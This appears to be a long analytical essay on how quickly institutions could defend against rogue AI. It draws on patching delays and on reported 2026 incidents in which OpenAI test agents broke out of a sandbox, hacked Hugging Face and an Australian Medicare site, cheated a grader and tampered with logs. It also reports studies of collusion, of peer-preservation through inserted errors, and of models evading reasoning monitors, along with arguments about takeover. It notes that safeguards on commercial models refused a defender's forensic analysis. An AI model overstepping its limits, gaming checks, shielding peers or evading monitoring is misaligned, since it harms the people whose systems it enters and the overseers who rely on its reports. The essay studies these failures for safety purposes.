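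It's too early to know whether the deadline works. CyberScoop reports that agencies have 180 days from the order, until 7 December, to meet the new times. The order doesn't bind private companies or local hospitals. Verizon's figures end before any of these changes, and nobody has yet shown that the patch gap has shrunk since Mythos appeared. It might even have grown, because there are many more fixes to install.

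Other institutions have adapted by doing less. NIST, the US standards agency, used to add details to every entry in its national database of security flaws, and did so for more than 42,000 entries in 2025. It now does this mainly for flaws that attackers have used and for flaws in software that is critical or that the federal government uses. A company that relied on NIST to explain the other entries must now judge for itself which ones matter.

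Anthropic is trying to reduce the maintainers' workload. In June, it said it would steadily move its support from finding flaws to disclosing them, fixing them and deploying the patches. In October, it launched a tool that lets maintainers request a scan and sort through the results themselves. This is useful for maintainers with time to spare, but Garrity complains that it moves the checking onto the people Glasswing promised to help.

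The fastest defenders can respond within hours. In October, somebody showed that the secret keys of an Indian company that vouches for websites were trivially easy to guess. Anyone with the keys could have impersonated any website. Hackaday reports that Google's Chrome blocked the affected certificates within two hours of the disclosure, and Mozilla did so in under three. Browser makers can do this because they already have permission to update almost every copy of their browsers. Other programs had no such protection and will take much longer to catch up.

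Java, a system that runs many business programs, had a similar problem in November. News of a serious flaw leaked early, and Oracle and the OpenJDK project released fixes the same afternoon. But users had to replace Java everywhere it was installed, including copies inside other software, and Hackaday notes that the usual tools for spotting vulnerable components would miss it. Some organisations will probably take months to install the fixes.

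Faster updates can't help with everything. Spies had been using a flaw in VMware's server software for more than two months before Broadcom, which owns VMware, released a fix. The firewall maker SonicWall told customers to replace an old line of products immediately, but many public bodies have to wait for a budget to do that. Automatic updates also give attackers a reason to break into the supplier. After someone broke into Optimizely, whose code runs on its customers' websites, the websites of 178 organisations began serving malicious code to visitors.

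### Would the same happen outside computer networks?

AI is unusually well suited to cyber defence. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) explains that because the field is digital, people can easily produce useful training data from normal operations, experiments or AI systems that practise against each other. A defender can also test a fix on a spare machine in minutes and copy it to a million others for almost nothing.

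Most other defences lack these advantages, so the figures from cyber defence probably understate how long they take to deploy. A vaccine needs trials, a factory and people to give the injections, and an air filter needs somebody to install it in a building. If organisations take 43 days to install a free fix for a flaw that criminals are already using, they will probably take much longer to fit a filter against a disease that doesn't exist yet.

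But attackers also slow down when they have to build things in the physical world. The PaperCut attacker could reach 78 organisations in an hour because every server was already online, whereas building 78 drone factories would take far longer. A delay of several weeks that might lose defenders a network could still leave them time to stop a factory, if they notice it.

Manipulation is harder to compare with either. A rogue AI could reach people through the internet as quickly as it reaches servers, but people can't be patched like software, and someone who has learned to recognise one trick may still fall for the next.

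The attackers in these figures also mostly want money or secrets, and most go after the easiest targets. A rogue AI trying to gain power might use a flaw against one carefully chosen target and then stay quiet. Cyber defence is easy to measure because of records like CISA's list, but such an attack might never appear in them.

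## How quickly did institutions respond when AI agents acted without permission in 2026?

A person chose the targets in the PaperCut campaign, but in several other incidents in 2026, AI agents broke into computers that nobody had told them to attack. AI companies were training or testing most of these agents. The companies, the victims and the Australian government have since published enough dates to measure how fast people reacted.

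Somebody has to notice such a break-in, work out that an AI did it, stop the AI, and tell the people it affected. These steps can come in almost any order. Hugging Face, for instance, cut off its intruder a week before anyone knew whose AI it was. In the table, "unknown" means that the public accounts discussed below give no date. The Medicare dates are in Australian time.

| Incident | Agents acted | Noticed | Traced to an AI | Contained | Affected body told |
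|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover of a software service inside OpenAI | 26 June | 27 June | 27 June | 5 July | OpenAI itself was affected |
| Break-in at Hugging Face | 11 to 13 July | By Hugging Face about 13 July, by OpenAI 19 July | To an AI by 16 July, to OpenAI's agents 20 July | At Hugging Face 13 July, at OpenAI 19 to 29 July | 20 July |
| Medicare statistics site, Australia | 19 June | By 12 August | By 12 August | Unknown | 10 September |
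| New South Wales government | About 1 October | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Within 48 hours |
| Three organisations, during Anthropic's tests | From April | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown, but public on 30 July |

Anthropic's incidents also came to light late. Anadolu Agency reported in July that the company's models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests, some of them as early as April.

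### The warnings OpenAI had

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model could attack software. It used a test called ExploitGym, in which an AI has to find a flaw in a program and show that it can exploit it. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally stop its models from helping with cyberattacks. It relied on a closed test environment to keep the models off the internet.

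The environment did not stay closed. According to OpenAI, one of its teams noticed in late May that an agent was using an improvised message board and that there had been forbidden internet access. On 26 June, agents took control of the service that supplied them with software packages. A monitoring tool raised an alarm the next day, and the staff on duty traced the activity to an ExploitGym test but advised that there was no need to stop it.

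The agents kept control for another week, until they overloaded the service and it crashed. On 5 July, staff discovered how much control the agents had and took the service offline. They deployed a rebuilt version and restarted the cyber tests on 7 July. By 8 July, agents were on the internet again.

According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. From late June, failing to act seems to have mattered more than missing the signs. The monitoring tool detected a problem within a day, and if staff had stopped the test on 27 June and kept it off, the Hugging Face breach two weeks later probably wouldn't have happened. One team at OpenAI had also seen the message board in May, but in early July the leaders of incident response either still didn't know about it or didn't see why it mattered.

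OpenAI has since extended its use of AI monitors that read the reasoning that models write down as they work. It says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. That may be true, but OpenAI made this judgement with hindsight, and its staff had already let one alarm pass. A new rule may help more. In June, staff needed a reason to stop the test, but OpenAI now expects those who receive a serious alarm to pause the work if they can't establish within 30 minutes that it is false.

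Even OpenAI, a leading AI company, had an adoption lag here. It already had monitors of this kind, but had used them mainly on agents that wrote code for its own staff and much less on research tests.

### From the break-in to the off switch

The agents worked out that Hugging Face might hold the answers to their test. They first got confidential data from its servers early on Saturday 11 July. Once they could run their own commands there, they gained administrator-level control over several groups of machines in less than 13 hours.

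Hugging Face's security team cut the agents off on Monday 13 July. According to *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), the IT company noze's summary of Hugging Face's own account, the agents' last action was at 14:14 that day. That was about 58 hours after the first data leaked.

Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the attack to an autonomous system of AI agents, but the company couldn't tell which model they ran on. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer asking whether the attack had affected its data.

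OpenAI learned more on 19 July, when a monitoring tool raised an alarm about activity inside its own systems. The next day, its investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere online. Hugging Face replied that it had already changed two of these credentials after the attack, and that its own investigation had turned up the name of an OpenAI server. The companies therefore worked out what had happened within about a day of the alarm, mostly by sharing their findings. If Hugging Face already had the server's name on 17 July, they could have done so three days earlier.

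OpenAI began stopping the tests about five and a half hours after the alarm. In the meantime, agents read 956 secrets from one of its stores, including credentials for its security monitoring tool. By 23 July, OpenAI thought it had shut down everything that used the research model's family, but it later found one more version and shut it down on 29 July.

Most of the agents stopped fairly quickly, but the last version ran for ten days after the alarm. OpenAI was switching off its own models on computers it controlled. An owner who didn't know its computers were running a hostile AI would probably take much longer.

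### AI on the defenders' side

Hugging Face used language models to sort its security alerts, and a combination of those alerts revealed the intruder. It then used AI agents to go through a log of more than 17,000 actions and work out what the attackers had done. Hugging Face says this analysis took hours instead of the usual days.

noze gives a less flattering picture of the first part. Several of Hugging Face's security tools raised alarms during the attack, but the company's systems didn't rank them as serious enough, so nobody put the pieces together while it was happening. About two-thirds of the agents' recorded actions came on the Saturday and Sunday. Hugging Face has since arranged for serious alarms to reach a person within minutes on any day of the week.

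Hugging Face first gave the log to leading commercial models for its investigation, but the suppliers' safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. According to noze, the models were Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable, and they did not distinguish between analyzing an exploit and launching one. Fable had returned to the market two weeks earlier with a stricter filter.

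Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model that it could run on its own computers without showing stolen credentials to anyone else. The agents had disguised much of the data they sent out, and a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets that Hugging Face found after decoding the data. A less thorough investigation could have left many stolen credentials in use.

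Nobody has published how long the refusals delayed Hugging Face's response. They didn't delay detection, because Hugging Face had its own system for that. GLM-5.2 was good enough for the analysis. A hospital would probably have fared worse, since few hospitals have staff who can set up a large AI model during an attack. Anthropic's programme that loosens the blocks for verified security professionals opened 12 weeks after the break-in. Hugging Face advises other defenders to vet a model they can run themselves before they need it. A hospital could pay its security contractor to do this.

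OpenAI could use its own best models, even without their usual safeguards, but it still learned about the attack from Hugging Face's announcement.

### How much like a rogue AI were these agents?

OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the agents' behaviour, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what they learned in six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI chose the dates they would study. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives these as 7 to 13 July, though the web version of the study starts on 26 June. Both periods begin after May, so the study is not an independent check on how OpenAI handled the signs that month.

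The researchers found that about 1,200 agents used the message board. Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents developed a cheat for the whole test within four hours. They then spent days trying to make the scoring program accept it, and some tried to alter logs. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes Hugging Face's slightly different view that the agents broke in to steal the answers, though in both accounts they were trying to get a good score.

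Seemingly impossible tasks may have encouraged the agents to cheat. According to OpenAI, 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks have never been solved by any model. These make up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

These agents used unauthorised methods, but unlike a rogue AI, they had an authorised aim, which was to pass the test. They found new ways out after OpenAI closed the old ones, which looks a bit like evading correction. But OpenAI found little evidence that they tried to deceive human reviewers as well as the automated graders, and it describes no attempt to stop staff from ending the tests. There is also no sign that any of them sought power, and a Hugging Face employee told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

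People would probably respond more slowly to an AI that did. It would have good reason to act rarely and quietly, whereas these agents took about 17,600 actions in under five days and wrote openly about their attempts to deceive the graders. OpenAI also had records of what its agents had done and could switch them off, but no company would have such records for an AI running on stolen computers.

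However, OpenAI had removed safeguards that its customers' products normally have. In early experiments after the incident, it found that the instructions and software it uses in those products could make attacks on outside infrastructure more than 100 times rarer in the same test. This suggests such incidents should be much rarer in ordinary use, but the lower rate doesn't help institutions notice the ones that still happen.

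Six days is also a short time to find out why 1,200 agents behaved as they did. METR wants independent researchers to trace the causes of such incidents back to the models' training, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, so it suggests publishing basic facts first.

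### The Medicare break-in

The Australian case began when OpenAI asked an agent to research public spending on medicine. The agent tried to get private data from a government health institute and failed. Between about 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June, it broke into a statistics site for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme, and opened files that weren't meant for the public. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent saw patient records.

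Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released in November. OpenAI noticed the break-in only when the Hugging Face attack led it to review billions of its agents' past runs. Its security team had written up the incident by 12 August, and OpenAI emailed the government on 10 September, 83 days after the break-in. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) dates the break-in a day earlier, to 18 June, but it was already 19 June in Australia when it happened.

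OpenAI therefore knew for at least 29 days before it told anyone in the Australian government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, met Australia's deputy prime minister in early September. The government received formal notice about a week later, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. On 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before telling the government.

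The notice went to a public email address where anyone can report security problems to Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. It arrived at 2:42 a.m. on a Thursday. Staff checked the inbox once a day and saw the message on Friday afternoon, almost 36 hours later. They began checking the flaw on Monday and confirmed it on Tuesday. The prime minister's office, the national cyber security coordinator and Australia's own AI safety institute did not hear about it until nine days after the email arrived.

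Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Kwon agreed with a member of the inquiry that Services Australia might never have known about the agent's actions without the email. Hugging Face, which used AI tools, noticed its intruder in about two days, but that intruder had taken thousands of actions. The activity at Services Australia would be much easier to miss, since OpenAI told the agency that the agent had read parts of some files, listed others and created a small test file. The comparison therefore doesn't show that the agency needed Hugging Face's tools.

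Australia had a plan for emergencies. The Australian Government's *Keep Australians safe*, part of the national AI plan, refers to the national crisis management framework in its section on preparing for AI incidents. However, the people who run a framework like this can't act until somebody alerts them. Governments can rehearse for a loss of control of AI, and even a small exercise might have helped here. If someone had sent a test warning to the agency's public inbox on a Thursday night, officials could have learned how long it took to reach the prime minister's office.

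### Which delays could better AI shorten?

The prime minister's office learned of the Medicare break-in roughly 92 days after it happened. OpenAI took up to 54 days to notice the break-in and another 29 to email the government. The news then took nine days to reach the prime minister's office.

Faster adoption of AI would mostly shorten the 54 days. If AI monitoring had caught the agent on the first day and nothing else had changed, the total would have fallen to about 38 days. If OpenAI had also sent its email within 48 hours, the total would have been about 11 days. Nine of those days would have been spent inside the government, so the bottleneck would have moved, as it did in software companies.

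OpenAI seems to have improved at both detecting hacks and reporting them. Kwon told the inquiry that the company now monitors models in real time during training, with an alarm if they use the internet in ways they shouldn't. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that this let OpenAI tell the New South Wales government about another hack within 48 hours. Although this is a single case that OpenAI had every reason to mention, 48 hours is much faster than 83 days.

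AI is also carrying out investigations that people couldn't do by hand. OpenAI says it spends more than $500,000 a day searching its old records for similar incidents. The search uses about 7,000 specialised chips to go through around 50 petabytes of data, and covers tests back to November 2025. By October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations around the world about incidents involving its agents. Most organisations can't search an AI company's records, so they depend on the company to find incidents and tell them.

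A chatbot could have drafted the email to Services Australia in seconds, but better AI does little to speed up the decision to send such an email. Kwon said the company had learned that it is "better to inform even with partial information", which people who handle data breaches have known for years.

Some of the delay inside the government could easily have been avoided. Services Australia already has a security centre that works around the clock. If a simple rule had forwarded the email there, staff could have read it within minutes, without any new AI. Checking the flaw took longer. An AI tool might have helped with that, but it couldn't have decided for officials whom to tell.

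Sometimes an ordinary human check is enough to prevent harm. In a test by Britain's AI Security Institute, an open-source maintainer rejected malicious code. Maintainers have always read code before accepting it, so this defence has no adoption lag. But it only works if they have time to read, and AI is already generating more reports about flaws than they can handle.

### Australia's new rules

Once the Australian government knew, it moved fairly quickly. It ordered a rapid review and accepted all 18 recommendations on 10 November, two months after the email. AI companies will have to report cyber incidents and misaligned behaviour by their models, according to Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. A new regulator will test models independently and impose large penalties for breaking the rules.

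The review also recommended deadlines for reports, with some protection from penalties for companies that meet them, which gives companies a reason to report early, when they still know very little. The government is also considering making it a crime for companies to fail to take reasonable steps to prevent their models from causing harm (Știrile ProTV, *Premierul Australiei vrea sancțiuni penale pentru companiile de IA care încalcă regulile*). The Medicare break-in apparently broke no existing law. The federal police didn't investigate it because nobody had formally reported a crime, whereas Hugging Face had reported its own break-in to law enforcement within days.

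Most of this is still only planned. National standards due by the end of 2026 are supposed to set out how companies should notify the Australian government, but it is unclear how much time companies will have to do so. The government intends to put its AI bill before parliament in 2027. Until a law passes, AI companies decide for themselves whether to tell Australia about a break-in, though OpenAI and Anthropic told the inquiry that they would welcome a duty to report.

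Such a duty would have addressed the 29 days that OpenAI waited, but not the 54 days before it noticed. The regulator could address those too by requiring companies to monitor their agents during training and tests. If the law took effect a year after the Medicare break-in, the time horizon of the best models would have doubled about three times by then, assuming it doubles every four months. A reporting deadline would still work for those newer models, but a rule that named particular monitoring tools could be out of date before it took effect.

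## Would the defenders' own AI be dependable?

The outside researchers who studied the Hugging Face attack had six days to review about 1,300 transcripts, most of them very long. They could not have done the work without AI, and they gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, although about 5 per cent of the attacking agents ran on the same model. Wijk and colleagues write that the reading agents made errors that nobody caught for some time, and often sided with the agent whose transcript they were reading. The researchers didn't notice Sol lying, but they couldn't rule it out.

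An institution under attack could easily be in the same position. Adopting AI quickly helps it only if the AI still functions properly and serves the institution when the attack comes.

### How one fault could disable many defenders

*Correlated failure* means that several AI systems fail in the same way at the same time because they share a model, a supplier or training methods. It could undermine a society's defences like this:

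1. A few companies make the frontier models, so thousands of institutions depend on the same handful of models.
2. These companies use similar training methods and data, so a fault in one model is likely to exist in others.
3. Many institutions' tools therefore overlook the same kind of attack.
4. The rogue AI may be a copy of a model that its opponents rely on. It would then share their tools' weaknesses, and could learn about them by studying itself.
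5. An attack that works against one institution would therefore work against many.

Suppose 1,000 hospitals each use an AI that has a 1 per cent chance of failing badly in any year. If the failures are unrelated, about ten hospitals are hit in a typical year, and the other 990 can take their patients. If all the hospitals share one model and one fault, none are hit in 99 years out of 100, and all 1,000 are hit together in the remaining year. Both cases average ten failures a year, but only the second would help an AI overpower a society.

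The fourth step also gives defenders an advantage. If they have a copy of the rogue AI's model, they can study how it behaves and what deceives it.

There is good evidence for the second step, at least for multiple-choice questions. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. On a leaderboard of 71 models, the average was 60 per cent, compared with 33 per cent if the models had picked wrong answers at random. On another leaderboard, with 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. One model from Google and one from the company Writer agreed on more than 99 per cent of the questions they both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

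They also simulated 20 firms that each interview the top quarter of applicants for the same job, with each firm using a model picked at random. If the firms' choices were unrelated, 0.75^20, or about 0.3 per cent of applicants, would get no interview. In the simulation, about 20 per cent got none. Defenders whose models make similar errors could likewise all miss the same intruder.

Some of this agreement is harmless. Certain wrong answers mislead people as well as models, and every model should reject a weak applicant. More worryingly, the more accurate the models were, the more similar their errors, even across companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found the same trend using a different measure. Neither study tested whether models miss the same intruders, and the models are now old. But if the trend has continued, the best tools on the market are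 also the most likely to make the same mistakes.

### Shared faults and deliberate cooperation

In a comment on Vitalik's essay, Abram Demski argues that similar training could make every company's AI alike and, separately, that the best AI systems could collude with each other. He also notes that an AI can start to act like another AI whose output is in its training data.

Models can share a fault without communicating or having common aims, and a shared fault is dangerous even if they never cooperate. Deliberate cooperation requires a common purpose, a way to coordinate, and some reason for each model to expect the others to do their part. Similar training makes cooperation more likely, since copies of one model could probably predict each other easily.

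The two problems also need different remedies. A company can often find a shared fault by testing one copy, and can then fix every copy. Cooperation might appear only when several systems run together, so each system could pass a test when run alone.

On the other hand, a single member can expose a conspiracy. Suppose 20 AI systems know about a plan, and each independently has a 10 per cent chance of reporting it. The chance that nobody reports it is 0.9^20, or about 12 per cent. But if all 20 are copies of one model in similar situations, they may all report it or all keep quiet, and the chance that nobody reports it could be close to 90 per cent.

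### Do AI systems report each other?

The answer seems to depend heavily on the model. Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026), in *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, formed 420 teams, each with three agents running the same model, and gave every agent a short programming task. One of the five tests for each task contradicted the instructions, so a program that followed the instructions couldn't pass them all. A fourth teammate, whose messages the researchers had written, either admitted to cheating, said it had reported the problem honestly, or stayed silent.

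With a silent teammate, 62.9 per cent of the agents cheated. This rose to 66.2 per cent when the teammate admitted cheating, and fell to 55.7 per cent when it had been honest. These are averages across seven models, which differed widely. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated, while GPT-5.6 Sol always did. DeepSeek V4 Pro cheated 78 per cent of the time with a silent teammate, 98 per cent with one that admitted cheating and 45 per cent with an honest one.

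When the teammate admitted cheating, the two Claude models told the user about it in 87 to 97 per cent of their final reports. The other models did so in at most 20 per cent. GPT-5.6 Sol's agents never opened the teammate's message and so had nothing to report, which means their silence doesn't show that they were unwilling. Telling agents that a human auditor would review the team chat did not reliably change how often they reported the cheating.

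This is encouraging for Claude's users, but the offence was small and the teammate confessed to it. Nobody knows whether the same models would report a serious plan that another AI was trying to hide. In the Hugging Face attack, Wijk and colleagues found that over 90 per cent of the 533 agents then active on the message board joined in, partly because they were generally inclined to help their "peers". At least one agent refused because it considered the activity malicious, according to a passage quoted under the forum version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*.

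A model may also protect another AI without joining in its misconduct. Potter and colleagues (2026), in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, gave eight models tasks in which following instructions could lead to the shutdown of another AI. All eight sometimes acted to protect it without being told to, for example by putting errors in their answers, and the highest rate was 99 per cent. This is a problem for anyone who wants to use one AI to grade another.

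*Peer-Preservation in LLMs* repeated part of the study with five of the models. The effect was mostly in the same direction, but its size was less certain, and the results for Gemini 3 Flash differed from the original by more than 20 percentage points. The replication also replaced the AI being graded with a human employee who would lose their job after a low score. The models protected the person about as much as they had protected the AI. Their behavior therefore seems to reflect reluctance to get a colleague sacked more than loyalty among machines, but a hospital would still get a misleading grade.

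The wording of a test can strongly affect its results. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) mentions Google DeepMind research suggesting that earlier cases of models scheming to avoid their own shutdown came largely from prompts that stressed how important a goal was. Dawn Song, who led the peer-preservation research, told Fortune that her team's prompts didn't mention protecting a peer.

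AI agents might also keep bad habits. *Sticky Collusion* (2026) looks at whether agents that have learned to collude continue after the reward ends or their partners change. In exploratory tests of one model, GPT-6-Luna, learning to collude didn't clearly lead to other misconduct. In 2 of 27 cases, colluding agents accepted work after a warning that it might be wrong. Fresh agents did so in none of 27, but the difference is too small to mean much.

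### Would well-behaved AI be strong enough?

Even perfectly loyal AI might lose. In *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* (2022), Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues that well-behaved AI may be no match for a rogue one, because its owners respect laws and hesitate to grant it power. ("AGI" stands for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do roughly whatever people can.) If he is right, the strategy-stealing assumption fails, because aligned AI could not fight for control as hard as rogue AI even if it were equally capable. The argument can be set out like this:

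1. The defenders' AI is as capable as the rogue AI and does what its owners want.
2. Its owners want it to obey the law, including laws that protect other people's property.
3. They are also unsure how far to trust it, so they limit what it can do.
4. The rogue AI has neither of these limits.
5. It therefore has more ways to win, and may win although it is no more capable.

A rogue AI might hide on 10,000 home computers in 40 countries. A hospital's AI might work out how to remove it, but removing it would mean breaking into other people's computers. The hospital could tell the police, who would have to persuade the police in 39 other countries to act.

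*If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* makes a related argument about AI that follows its owner's orders. If many groups have such AI and it can improve itself, whoever attacks first will probably win, so peaceful owners may lose to vicious ones. A reply under that piece points out that preventing other AI from taking control of the world may be much easier than taking control permanently. This is a good objection to Byrnes's argument too, because defenders only need enough options to stop the rogue AI, not every option it has.

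The first rogue AIs may also be weaker than the defenders. According to *AI offense-defense balance in a multipolar world*, an AI that expects its developer to shut it down might attempt a takeover with a low chance of success, because waiting would mean certain defeat. Defenders could then win while obeying every law. The attempt might also alarm governments enough to change the laws before a stronger AI appears.

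A rogue AI that breaks the law also risks being noticed each time it steals. This helps defenders less if the AI can finish its attack before anyone investigates.

Giving the defenders' AI more power, perhaps under emergency laws passed in advance, is the obvious answer to Byrnes, but it would also make a failure worse. An AI with permission to enter any computer in 40 countries might remove a rogue AI in an afternoon. If the defenders' AI turned out to have the same aims, it would be far more dangerous than the rogue one. Byrnes's argument is therefore most convincing while institutions have good reasons to distrust their AI, and it gets weaker as they find better ways to check the AI.

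### Can institutions manage with imperfect AI?

Institutions can manage with AI that sometimes fails if the failures don't all happen together, if each one does limited harm, or if something else catches it.

Using different suppliers makes it less likely that everyone fails at once. Suppose half of the 1,000 hospitals use one model and half use another, and each model has a 1 per cent chance of failing in a given year.

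| Hospitals' choice of models | Chance that all 1,000 fail | Chance that at least 500 fail |
|---|---|---|
| One model for everyone | 1 per cent | 1 per cent |
| Two models, where the failure of one brings a 50 per cent chance that the other fails | 0.5 per cent | 1.5 per cent |
| Two models with unrelated failures | 0.01 per cent | 2 per cent |

Variety makes it less likely that every hospital will fail, but more likely that some will. This is a good trade-off if the hospitals that still work can help the others, but a bad one if all the hospitals share a network that an intruder can enter through any of them.

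It is uncertain how much variety a second supplier adds. Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company agreed on their errors more often than otherwise similar pairs from different companies, by about 7 percentage points on the leaderboard of 349 models but only about 2 points on the leaderboard of 71. Models may differ more in how they behave than in what they get wrong. The gap between Claude and the other models in reporting a cheating teammate was very large, and *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* found that four models facing shutdown decisions fell into three groups: some overrode the decision, some refused to take part, and some complied fully.

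The Decoder reports that METR documented dozens of incidents of agent misbehaviour across all the major AI companies, so a hospital that changes supplier may get different problems rather than fewer.

*Narrow tools* limit the harm. A program that only labels logins as normal or suspicious can miss an intruder, but it can't copy patient records or shut down a ward. It is also much easier to test than a general agent, because the hospital can run it on thousands of old logins and count the mistakes. But it may be useless against a new kind of attack, and many narrow products contain one of the same few general models, so they may have that model's faults even though their permissions are narrow.

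*Cross-checks* use one model to examine another's work. If two models each miss 10 per cent of attacks and their mistakes are unrelated, only 1 per cent of attacks get past both. If the second model misses half of the attacks that the first misses, 5 per cent do. The second model still halves the number of missed attacks, but a hospital that planned for 1 per cent would miss five times as many as it expected.

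Kim and colleagues found that a model used as a judge overrates models less accurate than itself, because it marks their wrong answers as correct when it would have made the same mistake. This overrating was sometimes greater for models from the judge's own company. The judge also underrates models more accurate than itself, because it can't recognise the right answer to a question it would have got wrong.

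Ozer and colleagues used a better method to analyse their own experiment. Two models from different companies independently classified 1,452 pieces of text, which were not labelled with the model that had written them. A researcher then settled the 85 disagreements, about 6 per cent of the total. Another researcher classified a random sample of 252 items without seeing the models' answers. This sample can reveal mistakes that both models made, which a review of disagreements would miss. A hospital could check its security alerts in much the same way, but it would have to do so during an attack, with much less time.

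### Older models are weaker but better understood

An institution could also choose an older model that researchers have had more time to study. Long use reveals faults, and the institution can learn from other users' mistakes. But attackers will have had longer to study the model too, and age doesn't make a model better understood if nobody has tested it properly.

The case for older models became stronger in September 2026. Developers often monitor an AI by reading its written reasoning, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its written reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. OpenAI's findings come largely from tests in which it told Astra to evade monitoring, and Astra sometimes succeeded. OpenAI found no sign of messages hidden in ordinary text.

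OpenAI also says that Astra is better aligned than Sol. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. But if the flags depend partly on the model's written reasoning, some of the drop may come from Astra revealing less in that reasoning rather than misbehaving less.

So a hospital would have to choose between a model that seems to behave better and one that is easier to catch when it behaves badly. It would give up fairly little capability by choosing Sol, because Astra came out only about two months later. With a 4-month doubling time, that is a 1.4-fold gap, compared with 8-fold for a model 12 months behind the frontier. Many institutions will be using models that old anyway because of their adoption lag, so they will already face the 8-fold gap, whether or not anyone has used the time to study the models.

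Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes experts' alarm at Astra's use of *looped Transformers*, a design that runs the same layers of a network repeatedly. They worried less about Astra itself than about other companies taking the design further, until people could no longer read any of a model's reasoning. Kokotajlo urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry standard for keeping reasoning readable. Without such a standard, institutions that want a model they can monitor might have to keep using older models while the capability gap grows.

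Weaker models aren't always safer. In *Peer-Preservation in LLMs*, smaller models in the Qwen3.5 family generally protected peer models more than larger ones did. But a weaker model can be a useful check on a stronger one if it knows different things. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* found that these differences in knowledge were crucial to how much a strong model gained from training on a weaker model's answers.

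An institution could use old and new models for different jobs. A hospital might let the newest model search its software for flaws, because a technician can confirm each flaw on a spare machine. It could leave the power to disconnect a ward's computers to an older model with a long record of good behaviour. The hospital would then rely on a less capable model only for the second job, but an attacker would have good reason to focus on deceiving that model.

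## Can institutions adopt AI faster without creating new dangers?

Dividing jobs between an old model and a new one takes planning, and an institution that adopts AI in the middle of a crisis won't have time to plan. In *The AI Adoption Gap*, a report on the US government for the research organisation Forethought, Vaintrob (2025) warns against both slow and hasty adoption, and argues that going slowly now makes a rush later more likely.

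### How a slow start can end in a rush

Vaintrob worries that a government without good AI won't understand fast-moving problems or be able to check what AI companies are doing, so the companies will end up regulating themselves. Power could also shift within the government. The Defense Department has 70 to 90 per cent of federal AI contracts, so the civilian agencies that oversee technology could fall behind it.

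Adopting AI hastily has its own dangers. Whoever controls the government's AI might use it to access private data or quietly influence decisions. An untested military system might escalate a conflict. Other countries might feel threatened and rush to automate their own governments.

Her argument that delay leads to a rush goes like this:

1. As AI improves, the pressure on agencies to use it grows.
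2. An agency that waits gains no experience, trains nobody and tests no safeguards.
3. Then a crisis, such as an embarrassing hack, makes its leaders demand AI at once.
4. By then AI is more capable, so it can do more harm when it fails. There may also be fewer suppliers, which makes it harder to bargain.

A hospital that has tried an AI tool for two years knows which systems the tool needs access to, but one that buys the same tool the weekend after an attack may give it access to everything because nobody has time to work out what it needs.

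Vaintrob suggests preparing for two bad outcomes. In one, the government never catches up and becomes largely ineffective, so independent auditors, institutions in countries such as Britain or the Netherlands, and the AI companies' own safety rules would have to do some of its work. In the other, the government adopts AI late and in a hurry. She proposes preparing for this with standby teams of experts that agencies can borrow, training courses, and already tested tools.

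One objection readers raised in online discussions of the report was that officials who depend on AI will hesitate to restrict it, just as a government that does all its paperwork in Microsoft Office would hesitate to ban Office. The report's author replied that AI companies would have even more influence over a government with no experts of its own. That is a good reason to hire experts rather than buy AI subscriptions, since an agency can have thousands of AI users and nobody who understands how the AI works.

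The same critic thought the United States lacks good AI laws because politicians don't want them, not because officials are incompetent. Vaintrob replied that a government needs both willingness and competence. Australia's experience supports her. Its government was willing to act on the Medicare break-in, but the warning sat unread in an inbox for almost 36 hours.

Critics also noted that she offers no evidence that gradual adoption is safer than rapid adoption. If outsiders build tools for an emergency, the government still has to approve them, buy them and train people to use them, which could take as long as building its own. This is a strong objection to stockpiling software outside government, but a much weaker one to relying on contracts that agencies have already signed or experts who already have security clearance.

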